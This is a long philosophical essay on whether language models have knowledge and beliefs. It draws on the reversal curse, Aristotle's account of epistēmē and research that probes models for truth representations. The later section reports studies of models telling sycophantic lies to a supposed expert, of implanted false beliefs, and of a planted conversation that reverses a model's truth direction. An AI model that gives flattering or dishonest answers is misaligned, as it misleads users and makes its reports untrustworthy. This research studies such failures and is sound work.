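More text doesn't automatically solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that most things come up rarely in text, so even trillions of tokens leave many facts in only one order. They trained models on both ordinary text and a reversed copy that kept names intact, and the models did much better on reversal tasks. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data in a different way. Their one-billion-parameter model answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary training.

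If ordinary text mentions Valentina Tereshkova, then the first woman in space, then Tereshkova again, a model that reads from left to right also gets practice at going from the description to the name. *RECALL* (2025) found that repeated patterns like this can help models overcome the reversal curse without special training.

A model that answers questions in both directions may have learned each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B to fill in hidden parts of sentences, including the names of invented celebrities. On facts about these celebrities shown in only one order, BERT-Large answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the names, so the models never had to predict them, both scores fell to zero.

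They then compared activations in the MLP layers just before each model answered. If both directions drew on a single representation, we might expect the activations for a fact and its reverse to be more alike than those for unrelated facts. Instead they were far apart, and a simple probe found no consistent mapping between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models probably stored two entries, although they couldn't rule out a more complicated link. The comparison is also limited because a model about to produce a film title will be in a different state from one about to produce a director's name, even if both answers came from the same place earlier in the network.

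The gap between direct and reversed questions is now much smaller in frontier models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. When the model could reason first, the gap fell from about 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

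Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in reverse. But the models may be using only the forward association. If asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with "Oasis" as one of the options, a model could start from "Oasis", recall where the band first played, and see that it matches. Reasoning could help in a similar way if the model thinks of several bands and checks each one. In either case, models that choose the right option mostly have trouble producing the reversed fact unaided, rather than rejecting it.

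### Do people have the same problem?

People also recall many things better in one direction. Most of us can say the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies of the same effect. Calderon and colleagues compare failed recall in models to having a name on the tip of your tongue, when you are sure you know it and may remember it with some effort. We don't usually say that people in this state lack the knowledge, so it would be unfair to deny that GPT-5 knows something just because it sometimes fails on a reversed question.

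The failure with invented people is harder to excuse, because Berglund and colleagues know of no human case in which learning in one direction gives no help at all in the other. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) also gives direct evidence that people reverse associations without being taught to. Volunteers who were taught to match pairs of items in one direction showed signs of having learned the reverse, even though the experiment removed the accidental backward training that had affected most earlier studies.

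*Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* used brain scans to compare humans with monkeys. After learning that one item followed another, humans showed signs of surprise at wrong pairings, whether the items came in the original order or in reverse. Monkeys showed this only in the original order. Both experiments used arbitrary pairings rather than facts about the world, so they are only loosely comparable to the tests on models.

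The comparison may also be a little unfair to GPT-3. Someone who hears that Daphne Barrington directed a film can keep the sentence in mind and start from either the director or the film when thinking about it. The nearest equivalent for a model is probably having the sentence in its prompt, and GPT-3 reversed nearly every fact it was given that way. During training, its weights were adjusted only slightly after each batch of text.

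Still, that adjustment is what matters if we are asking what the weights hold. After training on sentences that began with "Daphne Barrington", GPT-3 could often identify the film when given her name, but could never name her when given the film. That looks like a one-way link between expressions rather than a single state that the model could use to answer questions in either direction.

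## Would a language model meet Aristotle's conditions for knowledge?

A model that answered "Ottawa" to every wording of the question, in both directions and in every language, would still lack what Aristotle called *epistēmē*. He set out his account in the *Posterior Analytics*, a fourth-century BC treatise on scientific knowledge. The Greek verb behind *epistēmē* was one of several ordinary words for knowing, but there he mostly used it for the state of an expert who grasps why something is so and that it could not be otherwise. Most human knowledge doesn't meet this standard either, so we learn little from a model's failure to meet it unless we can say which condition the model failed.

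### The cause and the necessity

According to Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, a person has epistēmē of a fact when

1. she knows its cause, and knows that this is its cause, and
2. she knows that the fact could not be otherwise.

"Cause" covers anything that answers the question "why?", including a reason in geometry. Aristotle's favorite example is that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, or 180°. Many people remember this from school, but someone with epistēmē can also prove it. One way is to draw a line through the triangle's top corner, parallel to the base. The three angles below the line form a straight angle, and because the lines are parallel, the outer two equal the triangle's other two angles. So the sum has to be 180°, whatever the triangle's shape.

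Aristotle called a proof of this kind a demonstration, meaning a deduction that gives epistēmē to anyone who grasps it. He had in mind the syllogism, an argument whose two premises share a "middle term" that links the other two terms. In "humans are animals, animals are mortal, so humans are mortal", the middle term is "animal". The premises of a demonstration must meet six conditions, so a valid syllogism with true premises isn't necessarily one.

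| The premises must be | Aristotle's reason |
| --- | --- |
| True | Nobody can know what is not so, for example that a square's side and diagonal have a common measure |
| Primary | Premises that could have a proof would need one before anyone knew them |
| Immediate | A starting point has no other proposition prior to it |
| Better known than the conclusion | We believe the conclusion because of the premises, so we must know them first and be surer of them |
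| Prior to the conclusion | A cause comes before what it explains |
| Causes of the conclusion | We have epistēmē of a thing only when we know its cause |

Aristotle uses "better known" in two ways. Things close to the senses are better known to us, while the most universal causes, which are furthest from the senses, are better known in themselves. For example, we notice an eclipse long before we work out what causes it.

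The necessity requirement affects anyone who learns from books. Aristotle describes a man who reaches a necessary conclusion through a link that happens to hold but might not have. If the link later fails, the man no longer knows the conclusion, although he remembers every step and neither he nor the fact has changed. Aristotle infers that the man didn't know it before either. Suppose a pupil believes the theorem about triangles because her textbook states it and the textbook is reliable. The theorem is necessary but the textbook's reliability isn't, so on this account she lacks epistēmē even if the book is never wrong.

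### The planets that do not twinkle

To separate knowing that something is so from knowing why, Aristotle gives two arguments about the planets.

| | Proof of the fact | Proof of the reason why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First premise | What does not twinkle is near | What is near does not twinkle |
| Second premise | The planets do not twinkle | The planets are near |
| Conclusion | The planets are near | The planets do not twinkle |

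Both arguments are valid, and both have true premises if, as Aristotle assumed, the heavenly bodies that don't twinkle are exactly the near ones. But being near causes the planets not to twinkle, rather than the reverse. The proof of the fact therefore gives us an excellent reason to believe its conclusion without explaining it. In the other proof, the middle term, being near, is the cause of the conclusion.

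Aristotle makes the same point about the moon. People infer that the moon is a sphere from the way its bright part grows during the month, but the bright part grows that way because the moon is a sphere. On this view, looking for an explanation means looking for the right middle term. If we ask why the moon is in eclipse, the middle term is the earth blocking the light. He adds that someone standing on the moon wouldn't need to ask, because she would see the earth getting in the way.

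### Where demonstrations start

If every premise needed a demonstration, nobody could finish one. Some of Aristotle's contemporaries concluded that there is no epistēmē. Others thought that demonstrations could be circular. Aristotle objected that a circular proof shows only that if something is so, then it is so, and that one could easily prove anything this way. He held that we know the first principles of a science, such as its definitions, without demonstration. He called this grasp *nous*, which translators often render as "intuition" or "insight".

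According to Aristotle, humans acquire nous through perception rather than being born with it. All animals perceive, and some retain what they perceive as memories. In humans, many memories of the same thing form a single experience, and from experience they grasp something universal, such as *human* rather than the man Callias. Aristotle compares this to a rout in battle that ends when one soldier makes a stand, then another, until the army is back in formation.

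Aristotle never defined nous, and scholars disagree about how much it requires. *Theoretical Nous in the Posterior Analytics* argues that it should be as demanding as epistēmē. Anyone can see that triangles are plane figures with three straight sides, but to have nous of this, on the paper's proposal, a geometer must also know that nothing else in geometry explains it, that it is necessary, and how to use it to demonstrate theorems. Knowing how to use it is a general ability, like being able to drive, and isn't tied to particular theorems.

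The Aristotle scholar David Bronstein leaves out the requirement about use. On his reading, it is enough to know that the definition is necessary and that nothing further explains it. The paper argues in reply that someone could know this about equilateral triangles and still think them useless for explaining anything else in geometry. That person seems to have missed something, so the more demanding version is probably the better one to apply to a model.

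### Experience without the why

Aristotle placed experience between perception and epistēmē, and it looks rather like what a language model has. In the *Metaphysics*, he describes a healer who has learned from experience that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others with a certain illness. Someone who judges that the remedy helps everyone of a particular constitution, such as phlegmatic people with burning fevers, has art, or skill that includes theory. The experienced healer may well cure more patients than someone who has only the theory, because treatment is given to individuals like Callias. But the healer knows only that the remedy works, while the person with art also knows why and so can teach, which Aristotle took as a sign of knowledge.

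Gregory Salmieri explains Aristotle's idea of experience in *Episteme, demonstration, and explanation* (Salmieri, Bronstein and colleagues, 2013), a symposium on the *Posterior Analytics*. An experienced person has associated many memories in a way that lets her reliably predict how things of some kind will behave, without knowing what the kind is or why its members behave that way. This description would also fit a network that has learned to predict text if "memories" were replaced with "examples".

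The network differs greatly from the healer because it learned from sentences rather than patients, and many of those sentences were explanations. A model can therefore produce the theorist's account of why a remedy works as easily as the healer's list of cures. In Aristotle's example, we can find out who has art by asking why the remedy works. With a model, we also need a way to tell whether it grasps the explanation or only repeats it.

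### Having knowledge, using it and reciting it

Aristotle considered people who recite explanations, and his treatment of them depends on the difference between having knowledge and using it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he calls epistēmē "a state of capacity to demonstrate". The Greek word for "state" is *hexis*, a settled condition that a person keeps even when she isn't exercising it, as a geometer still knows geometry while she eats lunch.

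In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which we call someone a knower. Any human being is a knower in the first sense, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar and can use it at will, unless something prevents it, is a knower in the second sense. Someone who is using that knowledge, for example to recognize that a letter is an A, is a knower in the third. Learning changes a person from one condition to another, but using what she has learned doesn't alter her, or at least not in the usual sense, just as building a house doesn't alter the builder.

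The *Nicomachean Ethics* applies this distinction to people who act against their better judgment. In Book VII, Aristotle says that someone who is asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge in one sense but not in another, and that strong passion puts people in a similar state. They may still say the right things, but this doesn't prove that they know them, because people in that state also recite demonstrations and verses by the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners string phrases together before they understand them. Aristotle compares people overcome by passion to actors speaking their lines.

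The beginner still needs time for the knowledge to become part of her. The Greek verb in the passage literally means "to grow together" (the website Sententiae Antiquae prints the Greek beside a translation).

The drunk geometer and the beginner say the same words, but the drunk has knowledge that he can't use properly until he is sober, while the beginner doesn't have it yet. A model that fails a question might be like either of them. GPT-5 looks more like the drunk when it fails to recall facts that it can reproduce in another context, whereas GPT-3 looks more like the beginner when it can't reverse any of the facts about invented people.

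### Not "justified true belief"

Papers on AI sometimes credit Aristotle with a different definition. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, take knowledge "in the standard, Aristotelian sense of justified true beliefs" and argue that a model can acquire knowledge of the world from text, without direct contact with the things the text is about. The attribution is wrong, though their argument doesn't depend on it. Aristotle's definition of epistēmē requires an explanation and a grasp of necessity, and doesn't mention justification. The pupil with the reliable textbook has a justified true belief about triangles, and someone who infers that the planets are near because they don't twinkle has one about the planets, but neither has epistēmē.

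Philosophers usually trace the idea of knowledge as justified true belief to Plato. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinions are fine while they stay put, but that they run away until someone ties them down by working out the explanation. *Theoretical Nous in the Posterior Analytics* also traces Aristotle's definition of knowledge to this passage. But Socrates asks for an explanation of why the opinion is true, which is closer to Aristotle's requirement than to the modern idea of good enough evidence.

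Because the conditions for epistēmē are so strict, scholars disagree about whether "knowledge" is the right word for it. Michael Frede, a historian of ancient philosophy, held that it is. On his reading, demonstration turns mere opinion into knowledge, and we "know" anything else only in a debased sense. Jonathan Barnes and Myles Burnyeat preferred "understanding". They had a good reason, since an astronomer who can't explain why the planets don't twinkle may still know that they don't. But Aristotle also requires the knower to be unshakably convinced, which sounds more like a condition on knowledge than on understanding. One English version of *The Nicomachean Ethics* uses "systematic knowledge" because, as a note explains, epistēmē includes mathematics, logic and music theory as well as natural science.

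Salmieri thinks both sides draw the line in the wrong place. Aristotle's general word for knowledge was *gnōsis*, which covered everything from the sensations of simple animals to the learning of a sage. He treated *epistēmē* as one of the best kinds of *gnōsis*. On this reading, if ice is water made solid by the absence of heat, someone who learns why ice forms comes to know the fact that ice exists more precisely, rather than learning a second fact.

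The choice of reading matters for a model that can report a fact but not explain it. On Frede's reading, the model lacks knowledge in the proper sense, while on Barnes and Burnyeat's it lacks understanding but may still know the fact. If Salmieri is right, the model might have a lower grade of knowledge, but it would still have to be aware of the fact in some way. Aristotle's lowest grade is perception, which a model trained only on text doesn't have.

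### Why Ottawa is the wrong example

Neither people nor language models have epistēmē that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Aristotle says that there is no demonstrative knowledge of accidents, the features that a thing might have lacked, and Ottawa might not have been the capital. Queen Victoria chose it in 1857 and could have chosen Toronto. A historian can explain why she made that choice, but can't show that she had to.

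The fact is also about a particular city, and most scholars think that Aristotle restricted demonstrative knowledge to universal truths. Sirkel (2025), in *Aristotle on Demonstrative Knowledge*, disagrees. The argument turns on a passage that denies "unqualified" demonstration of perishable things but allows demonstration of them "as if accidentally". Most translators leave out the "as if", which makes it easy to confuse this with the accidental knowledge that Aristotle dismissed as sophistry. Sirkel reads the phrase as allowing a qualified kind of demonstration, such as this one about a triangle on a blackboard:

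1. All triangles have angles that add up to two right angles.
2. This figure is a triangle.
3. So this figure has angles that add up to two right angles.

The conclusion is about a perishable object and holds only while the object exists. But during that time the object is essentially a triangle, so it must have the property, and it has it because it belongs to a kind whose members all do. A geometer who has not yet seen the blackboard knows about this triangle in one way but not in another, much as someone can know Coriscus but not recognize him in a mask. In Sirkel's terms, she has potential knowledge of the triangle, which she makes actual by recognizing it as a triangle.

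Even on Sirkel's generous reading, Ottawa's being a capital doesn't meet the necessity condition. Sirkel's reading ties necessity to essence, so a particular thing must have the property because of what it is. Being a capital isn't part of what Ottawa is, and it doesn't follow from anything that is. The city existed before 1857 under the name Bytown, and it would still exist if the government moved. A fair test of whether a model could have epistēmē would use questions about triangles instead.

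### Weights as a settled state

For the theorem about triangles, a language model has something like both of Aristotle's ways of knowing. Its weights persist while the model is idle, as a geometer's knowledge persists while she sleeps, and its activations exist only while it processes a prompt, like her reasoning as she works through the proof. Training changes the weights, as teaching changes a pupil, but running the model normally leaves them unchanged, much as Aristotle says that building does not alter a builder.

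The analogy is also weaker because a bare model computes only when someone runs it on a prompt, whereas Aristotle says later in *On the Soul* that a man of science can exercise his knowledge on his own initiative. Engineers can write a program that keeps prompting a model with no user present, but then the program, rather than the model, starts each computation. This difference may not matter much, since a geometer who only ever answered other people's questions would still know geometry.

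A more serious difference is that epistēmē is directed at truth. Aristotle counts it, along with nous, among the states of mind that are always true. Depending on the prompt, a model's weights can produce a correct proof about triangles, a confused student's attempt at one, or a pamphlet arguing that the earth is flat. A geometer can also write a bad proof, perhaps to test her students, but she uses her knowledge of the good proof to do it. To call the weights a hexis of geometry, we would need evidence that the model's correct proofs and deliberate mistakes both draw on something similarly stable. Even that would be at most one aspect of the weights, since the same numbers are also used for French grammar and recipes.

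Aristotle may also require a knower to be a particular kind of thing. In *On the Soul*, he says that a person who has learned nothing yet is already a potential knower because of the kind of being she is. In the *Metaphysics*, he says that lifeless things act without knowing what they do, as fire burns. If these remarks are part of his account of knowledge, no language model could have epistēmē, however well it performed. But he mentions fire to make a point about manual workers, who he says also act without knowing what they do, because they work from habit and don't know the causes. This suggests that knowing the cause was what mattered to him. He defines epistēmē in terms of causes and necessity and doesn't specify what the knower has to be made of, so we can apply his definition to a model without first settling whether a lifeless thing could ever know.

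### Telling a grasp from a recital

A current chatbot can write out the proof about triangles and add that the result holds necessarily, but so could an actor with the right script. Aristotle offered only one test for telling knowledge from recitation, his remark about teaching, but his examples suggest others.

One test is to change the case. Above the atmosphere, stars do not twinkle, although they are still far away. Someone who has only memorized the two syllogisms about planets cannot explain this, because "what does not twinkle is near" is false there. Someone who grasps the explanation can revise it by reasoning that distance must matter because air does something to the light of very distant objects. This example is probably in a model's training data, so a fair test would use an invented mechanism. We could describe two events that always occur together and ask what would happen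 to each if we prevented the other. A model that had learned only that the events occur together would have no basis for treating them differently.

The experiments on implanted claims suggest how such tests might turn out. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained only on paraphrases of one description could state a claim but were poor at applying it. They resemble Aristotle's beginners, who can say the words but have not yet had time to absorb their meaning. The claims were false, so the models gained no knowledge of them. But models trained on varied documents applied them better, which suggests that a model can absorb meaning to different degrees, and absorbs more with the right training.

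We can also examine a model's internal states, not just its answers. In the Dallas experiment, replacing the internal state for Texas changed the model's answer. That state worked much like a middle term, since it linked Dallas to Austin, but it wasn't an explanatory one, because the location of Dallas isn't why Austin is a capital.

Researchers could try something similar with the theorem about triangles. They could look for the internal state that corresponds to the parallel line, replace it with one for a line that isn't parallel, and see whether the model still concludes that the angles add up to 180°. If it did, the proof it gave probably had nothing to do with how it reached the conclusion. If it didn't, that would show that the premise helped produce the conclusion, which the first argument about the planets also requires, but not that the model treats the premise as the reason why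 the conclusion is true.

### The triangle, condition by condition

The requirement that the premises be true is the easiest for a model to meet. Standard geometry proofs appear in many texts, and a good model will usually reproduce them correctly. It can also list the axioms and definitions on which a proof rests, which meets the requirement that the premises be primary and immediate, at least in words.

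The demand that premises be better known than the conclusion is harder to meet. A person with epistēmē is surer of the principles than of the theorem, and is sure of the theorem because of them. A model's confidence in a sentence depends on its training, and "the angles of a triangle add up to 180°" is surely more common in ordinary text than the principle about parallel lines that the proof relies on. So a model could easily be more confident of the conclusion than of the premises. The same is true of most schoolchildren, which is one reason Aristotle would deny them epistēmē.

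Aristotle also wanted the knower's conviction to be unshakable. Some models give up a claim when a user pushes back, as Slocum and colleagues found when they challenged models that had picked up false claims from a prompt. But firmness isn't enough for knowledge, since models that had learned from training documents that people bake cakes at 450°F mostly held on to that false claim. In his discussion of acting against knowledge, Aristotle remarks that some people, such as Heraclitus, believe their mere opinions as strongly as others believe what they know. We would want a model's conviction to depend on the explanation, so that it gives way if someone finds a real gap in the proof and holds firm if someone merely repeats that the model is wrong.

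To test whether a model grasps why the theorem is necessary, we can ask it what the theorem depends on. The theorem covers only flat surfaces, and its proof needs exactly one line through a corner of the triangle that is parallel to the opposite side. On a globe, where the "straight lines" are great circles such as the equator, there are no parallels, and the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°. A model that can explain this, and can work out the effects of less familiar changes to the axioms, is doing more than repeating the word "necessarily".

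The remaining question is whether a model could grasp first principles. Its behavior could meet the requirements in *Theoretical Nous in the Posterior Analytics*, since it can generate a statement that a definition has no proof and use the definition to prove new things. Aristotle's account of how people come to have nous is a bigger obstacle, because he thinks it starts from perception, and a model trained only on text has never perceived a triangle. Many models are now trained on images too, but it isn't clear that this counts as perceiving.

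Training resembles part of Aristotle's account, since it draws something general out of many particular cases. But the generalization may be about the wrong things. Some of the MLP keys that Geva and colleagues examined responded to text ending in a particular word, which is a kind of universal, but one about text rather than the world. Aristotle had no reason to decide whether nous must come through perception or whether that is just how humans get it.

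### Proofs checked by Lean

The comparison with reciting Empedocles has a limit, because in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no human had proved before. However they found these proofs, they weren't repeating lines they had read.

Some of these proofs came with a version for Lean, a language for writing proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. When Lean accepts a proof, we know that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions in the code. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem. If it does, and if the axioms are necessary truths, then the theorem is a necessary truth as well. The proof then meets many of Aristotle's requirements, but Lean doesn't check whether the premises explain the conclusion. Suppose we enter as an axiom that a heavenly body is near if and only if it doesn't twinkle. Lean will accept a proof that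 the planets are near because they don't twinkle, and also a proof that they don't twinkle because they are near, although for Aristotle only the second explains its conclusion.

A proof by cases shows the same thing within mathematics. We could prove the theorem about triangles separately for equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles. Since every triangle is one of these, Lean would accept that the theorem holds for all triangles. Sirkel explains that Aristotle considers this example and says that someone who proved the theorem this way would know it only "in the sophistical way". She would have missed that each figure has the property because it is a triangle, not because its sides are equal or unequal.

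Better software wouldn't solve this problem, because the explanation isn't another line of the proof. *Theoretical Nous in the Posterior Analytics* points out that Euclid often uses words like "therefore" but hardly ever says that one thing explains another. If "P because Q" were a further theorem, a geometer would need to know why it was true, and then why that was true, and so on without end. Aristotle avoids this regress by using a different verb for the way we know the cause. On the paper's reading, the geometer simply sees that Q explains P, and she could have every line of the proof in front of her without seeing this.

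A checked proof doesn't settle whether its author, human or model, has epistēmē. By Aristotle's rules, much of modern mathematics isn't demonstration. He held that we can't prove geometrical theorems by arithmetic, because each science has to argue from its own principles, but mathematicians have been proving them with algebra since the seventeenth century. It would be unreasonable to deny a model epistēmē on these grounds while granting it to those mathematicians.

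A better test is what an author can do with a proof after finding it. To simplify a proof or strengthen its result, a mathematician usually has to see which parts of the argument matter. If she succeeds, we have good evidence that she understands why the result holds and not just that it does.

We could ask a model for the same kind of evidence. After it finds a new proof, we could ask it to remove a hypothesis and identify the step that fails, to tell a colleague which of two equivalent conditions explains the other, and to adapt the construction to a problem where the original proof doesn't apply. If it did all this reliably for mathematics outside its training text, we would have about as much reason to credit it with knowing why as we usually have with a human mathematician. The remaining objections would be about whether a model can have a hexis at all and where its grasp of the first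 principles came from.

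## Can a language model have beliefs?

Many people know, in the ordinary sense, that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, although nobody has epistēmē of it. On most modern analyses, this ordinary kind of knowledge requires belief, so a language model without beliefs would know nothing, however often it answered correctly.

### Three views of belief

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the right causal role in the believer's thinking and behavior. On this view, a model believes that Ottawa is the capital of Canada only if something inside the network represents this and the network uses that representation, for instance when it works out where the Canadian parliament meets.

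Dispositionalists hold that believing Ottawa is the capital of Canada means being disposed to act as if it is, whatever goes on inside the believer. On this view, a model would need a stable tendency to answer questions, make plans and correct mistakes in line with that belief.

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain what it does. This view needs some limits because, as Wilder observes in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, we can explain any behavior if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences. A model that answers "Toronto" when asked for the capital of Canada might believe that Toronto is the capital, or it might believe that Ottawa is and want to mislead us. Wilder concludes that we have to compare the system with what a rational agent would believe in its place.

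### Evidence from a board game

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They think nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of the two. They are fairly confident that models have internal representations, arguing that models meet five conditions taken from different philosophical theories.

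| Condition on a representation | Some of their evidence |
| --- | --- |
| It carries information about the world | A probe can read the state of a game board from a model's activations |
| It affects behavior | Changing those activations changes the moves the model predicts |
| It supports something like ordinary reasoning | A model trained on a kind of addition first memorized answers, then learned a general method |
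| Its structure mirrors what it represents | GPT-3 saw numerical codes for shades of red and could then match codes to shades of blue |
| A selection process produced it | Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce prediction errors |

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The lists looked like "F5 D6 C3", and the model was never given the rules or shown a board. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

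The probes might have computed the board themselves from traces of the moves. To rule this out, Li's team edited the activations to change a probe's output for a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. The predictions matched even for boards that no legal game could produce.

A board game is very different from Canadian geography, and Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello are a bit like a grammar. They also cite evidence that the model's moves depend partly on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that a network trained to predict sequences can't represent what the sequences are about.

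Another objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that you believe something only if you can change your mind about it when you get strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it might seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply by distinguishing dispositional beliefs, which you have even when you aren't thinking about them, from occurrent beliefs, which are active now. They suggest that a model's weights would store its dispositional beliefs and its activations would carry its occurrent ones. The activations do respond to new evidence in the prompt.

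*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides an example. Suppose someone out of sight keeps switching between two weighted coins, and we see only the results of the tosses. After each toss, an ideal observer would assign a probability to each coin being the one in use. The paper reports that when ordinary language models were given long sequences from similar hidden processes, simple probes could recover the ideal observer's probabilities from the models' activations. These are beliefs only in a thin, statistical sense, but they change with the evidence.

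### Does a model act on anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have dispositions to act. A bare model only produces text or probabilities, which seems a poor basis for attributing goals. They don't think this is a serious problem, since we would still attribute beliefs to a person whose whole life consisted of sending messages. Models also now control robots and computers. A coding agent can break a task into parts, write the code, run tests and try something else when they fail. It is natural to say that the agent believes a certain file has a bug and wants to fix it.

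They give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goals, each session usually starts with no memory of the last, and the agent's behavior may come from a mix of influences (its training, hidden instructions and the user's prompt) rather than a coherent set of desires. The first reason seems weak, because an employee who follows instructions still has beliefs about the work.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. If a small change in the prompt can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as serving one set of goals in light of one set of beliefs. One reply is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. The beliefs would then belong to an agent that lasts for one conversation, not to GPT-5. Another reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers, and that models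 sometimes say things they don't believe. Wilder's point applies to this reply, since we could explain away any inconsistency as a lie. We would need independent evidence of what the model believed, and Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are better placed to get it because researchers can examine every activation.

### Four standards for a belief inside a network

We can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if she bets correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the dollar and might not care about money if it could. They therefore suggest looking inside the network for a representation of truth, meaning some way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and uses these marks in producing its output. They propose four standards for such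 a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what researchers read from the representation is mostly true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as capital cities rather than disputed questions in economics. This is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. But accuracy isn't enough, because other properties, such as being easy to check online, correlate with truth in any set of test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein found a simpler problem with probes that other researchers had trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were right more than 80% of the time about common facts, but only 40–60% of the time when the test included negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

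Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If a probe classifies "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as true, it should classify the negation as false and "Canada's capital is Ottawa" as true. It should also classify compound sentences, such as "Ottawa is in Canada and Proust was French", consistently with their parts. These checks are an internal version of the substitution tests, and researchers can use them even when they don't know the answer. For example, the probe should classify exactly one of "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" as true. But coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what is true in some imaginary world could be just as coherent.

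Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects. A model would fail this standard if one pattern marked truths about cities and the opposite pattern marked truths about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the standard is partly for researchers' benefit, because it lets them train a probe on one subject and use it on another. A model without a uniform representation might still track the truth in a more piecemeal way. That seems right, since we would still say that people have beliefs about both geography and arithmetic even if their brains handled the two subjects differently.

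The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from "true" toward "false" and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation. Reliance is hard to test in general because an honest speaker and a liar can use the same true belief to say different things.

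### Looking for a truth direction

Most researchers look for a "truth direction", a direction in the model's activation space along which true statements generally lie further than false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the activations in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. Truth was easiest to read in the early to middle layers, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model failed to distinguish true from false.

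*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four standards directly. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. The models were only moderately coherent, and they met the uniformity standard when the probes' training data covered a wide range of subjects. Coherence may improve as models become more capable, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represented truth more consistently across statements and their negations. But the same study also challenged the assumption that every model has a truth direction.

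Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) examined uniformity in more detail in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true example above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four.

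The same probes did little better than chance (about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or math question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie, which assumes that the model believed its first answer and that the expert hadn't persuaded it. The probes were also close to chance when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made a false statement the expected one.

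A probe trained on all these kinds of examples together did well on all of them, so some directions track truth quite generally. Other directions worked for only one subject. Ying and colleagues concluded that the same network contains both kinds, as well as directions that work for several subjects but not all.

The general directions look like the best candidates for a belief representation, but they did worse on use. Ying's team added different truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in the ratio of a correct answer's probability to a wrong one's. Directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, whereas the general direction also reflected sycophancy. Even so, for a direction to be a belief representation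 in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, it should both be uniform and guide the output.

The choice of probe also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe predicted 32% of them correctly, and a more flexible one predicted 88%. The flexible probe wasn't just solving the questions itself, because the same kind of probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels. A simple probe's failure to find a belief is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

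### How a conversation can reverse the direction

People's beliefs are usually fairly stable from one hour to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs should be stable too, and later research suggests that this matters a lot. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B using general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Some prompts told the model it was "opposite day", so that the direction would reflect which answer was true, not just which one the model was supposed to give.

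They then showed the model conversations written in advance, as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues measured how the direction separated true from false answers using

margin = sum over questions of (score of true answer − score of false answer)

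The margin stayed positive throughout for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, so the false answers now looked more "true" than the true ones. The model's accuracy changed in a similar way.

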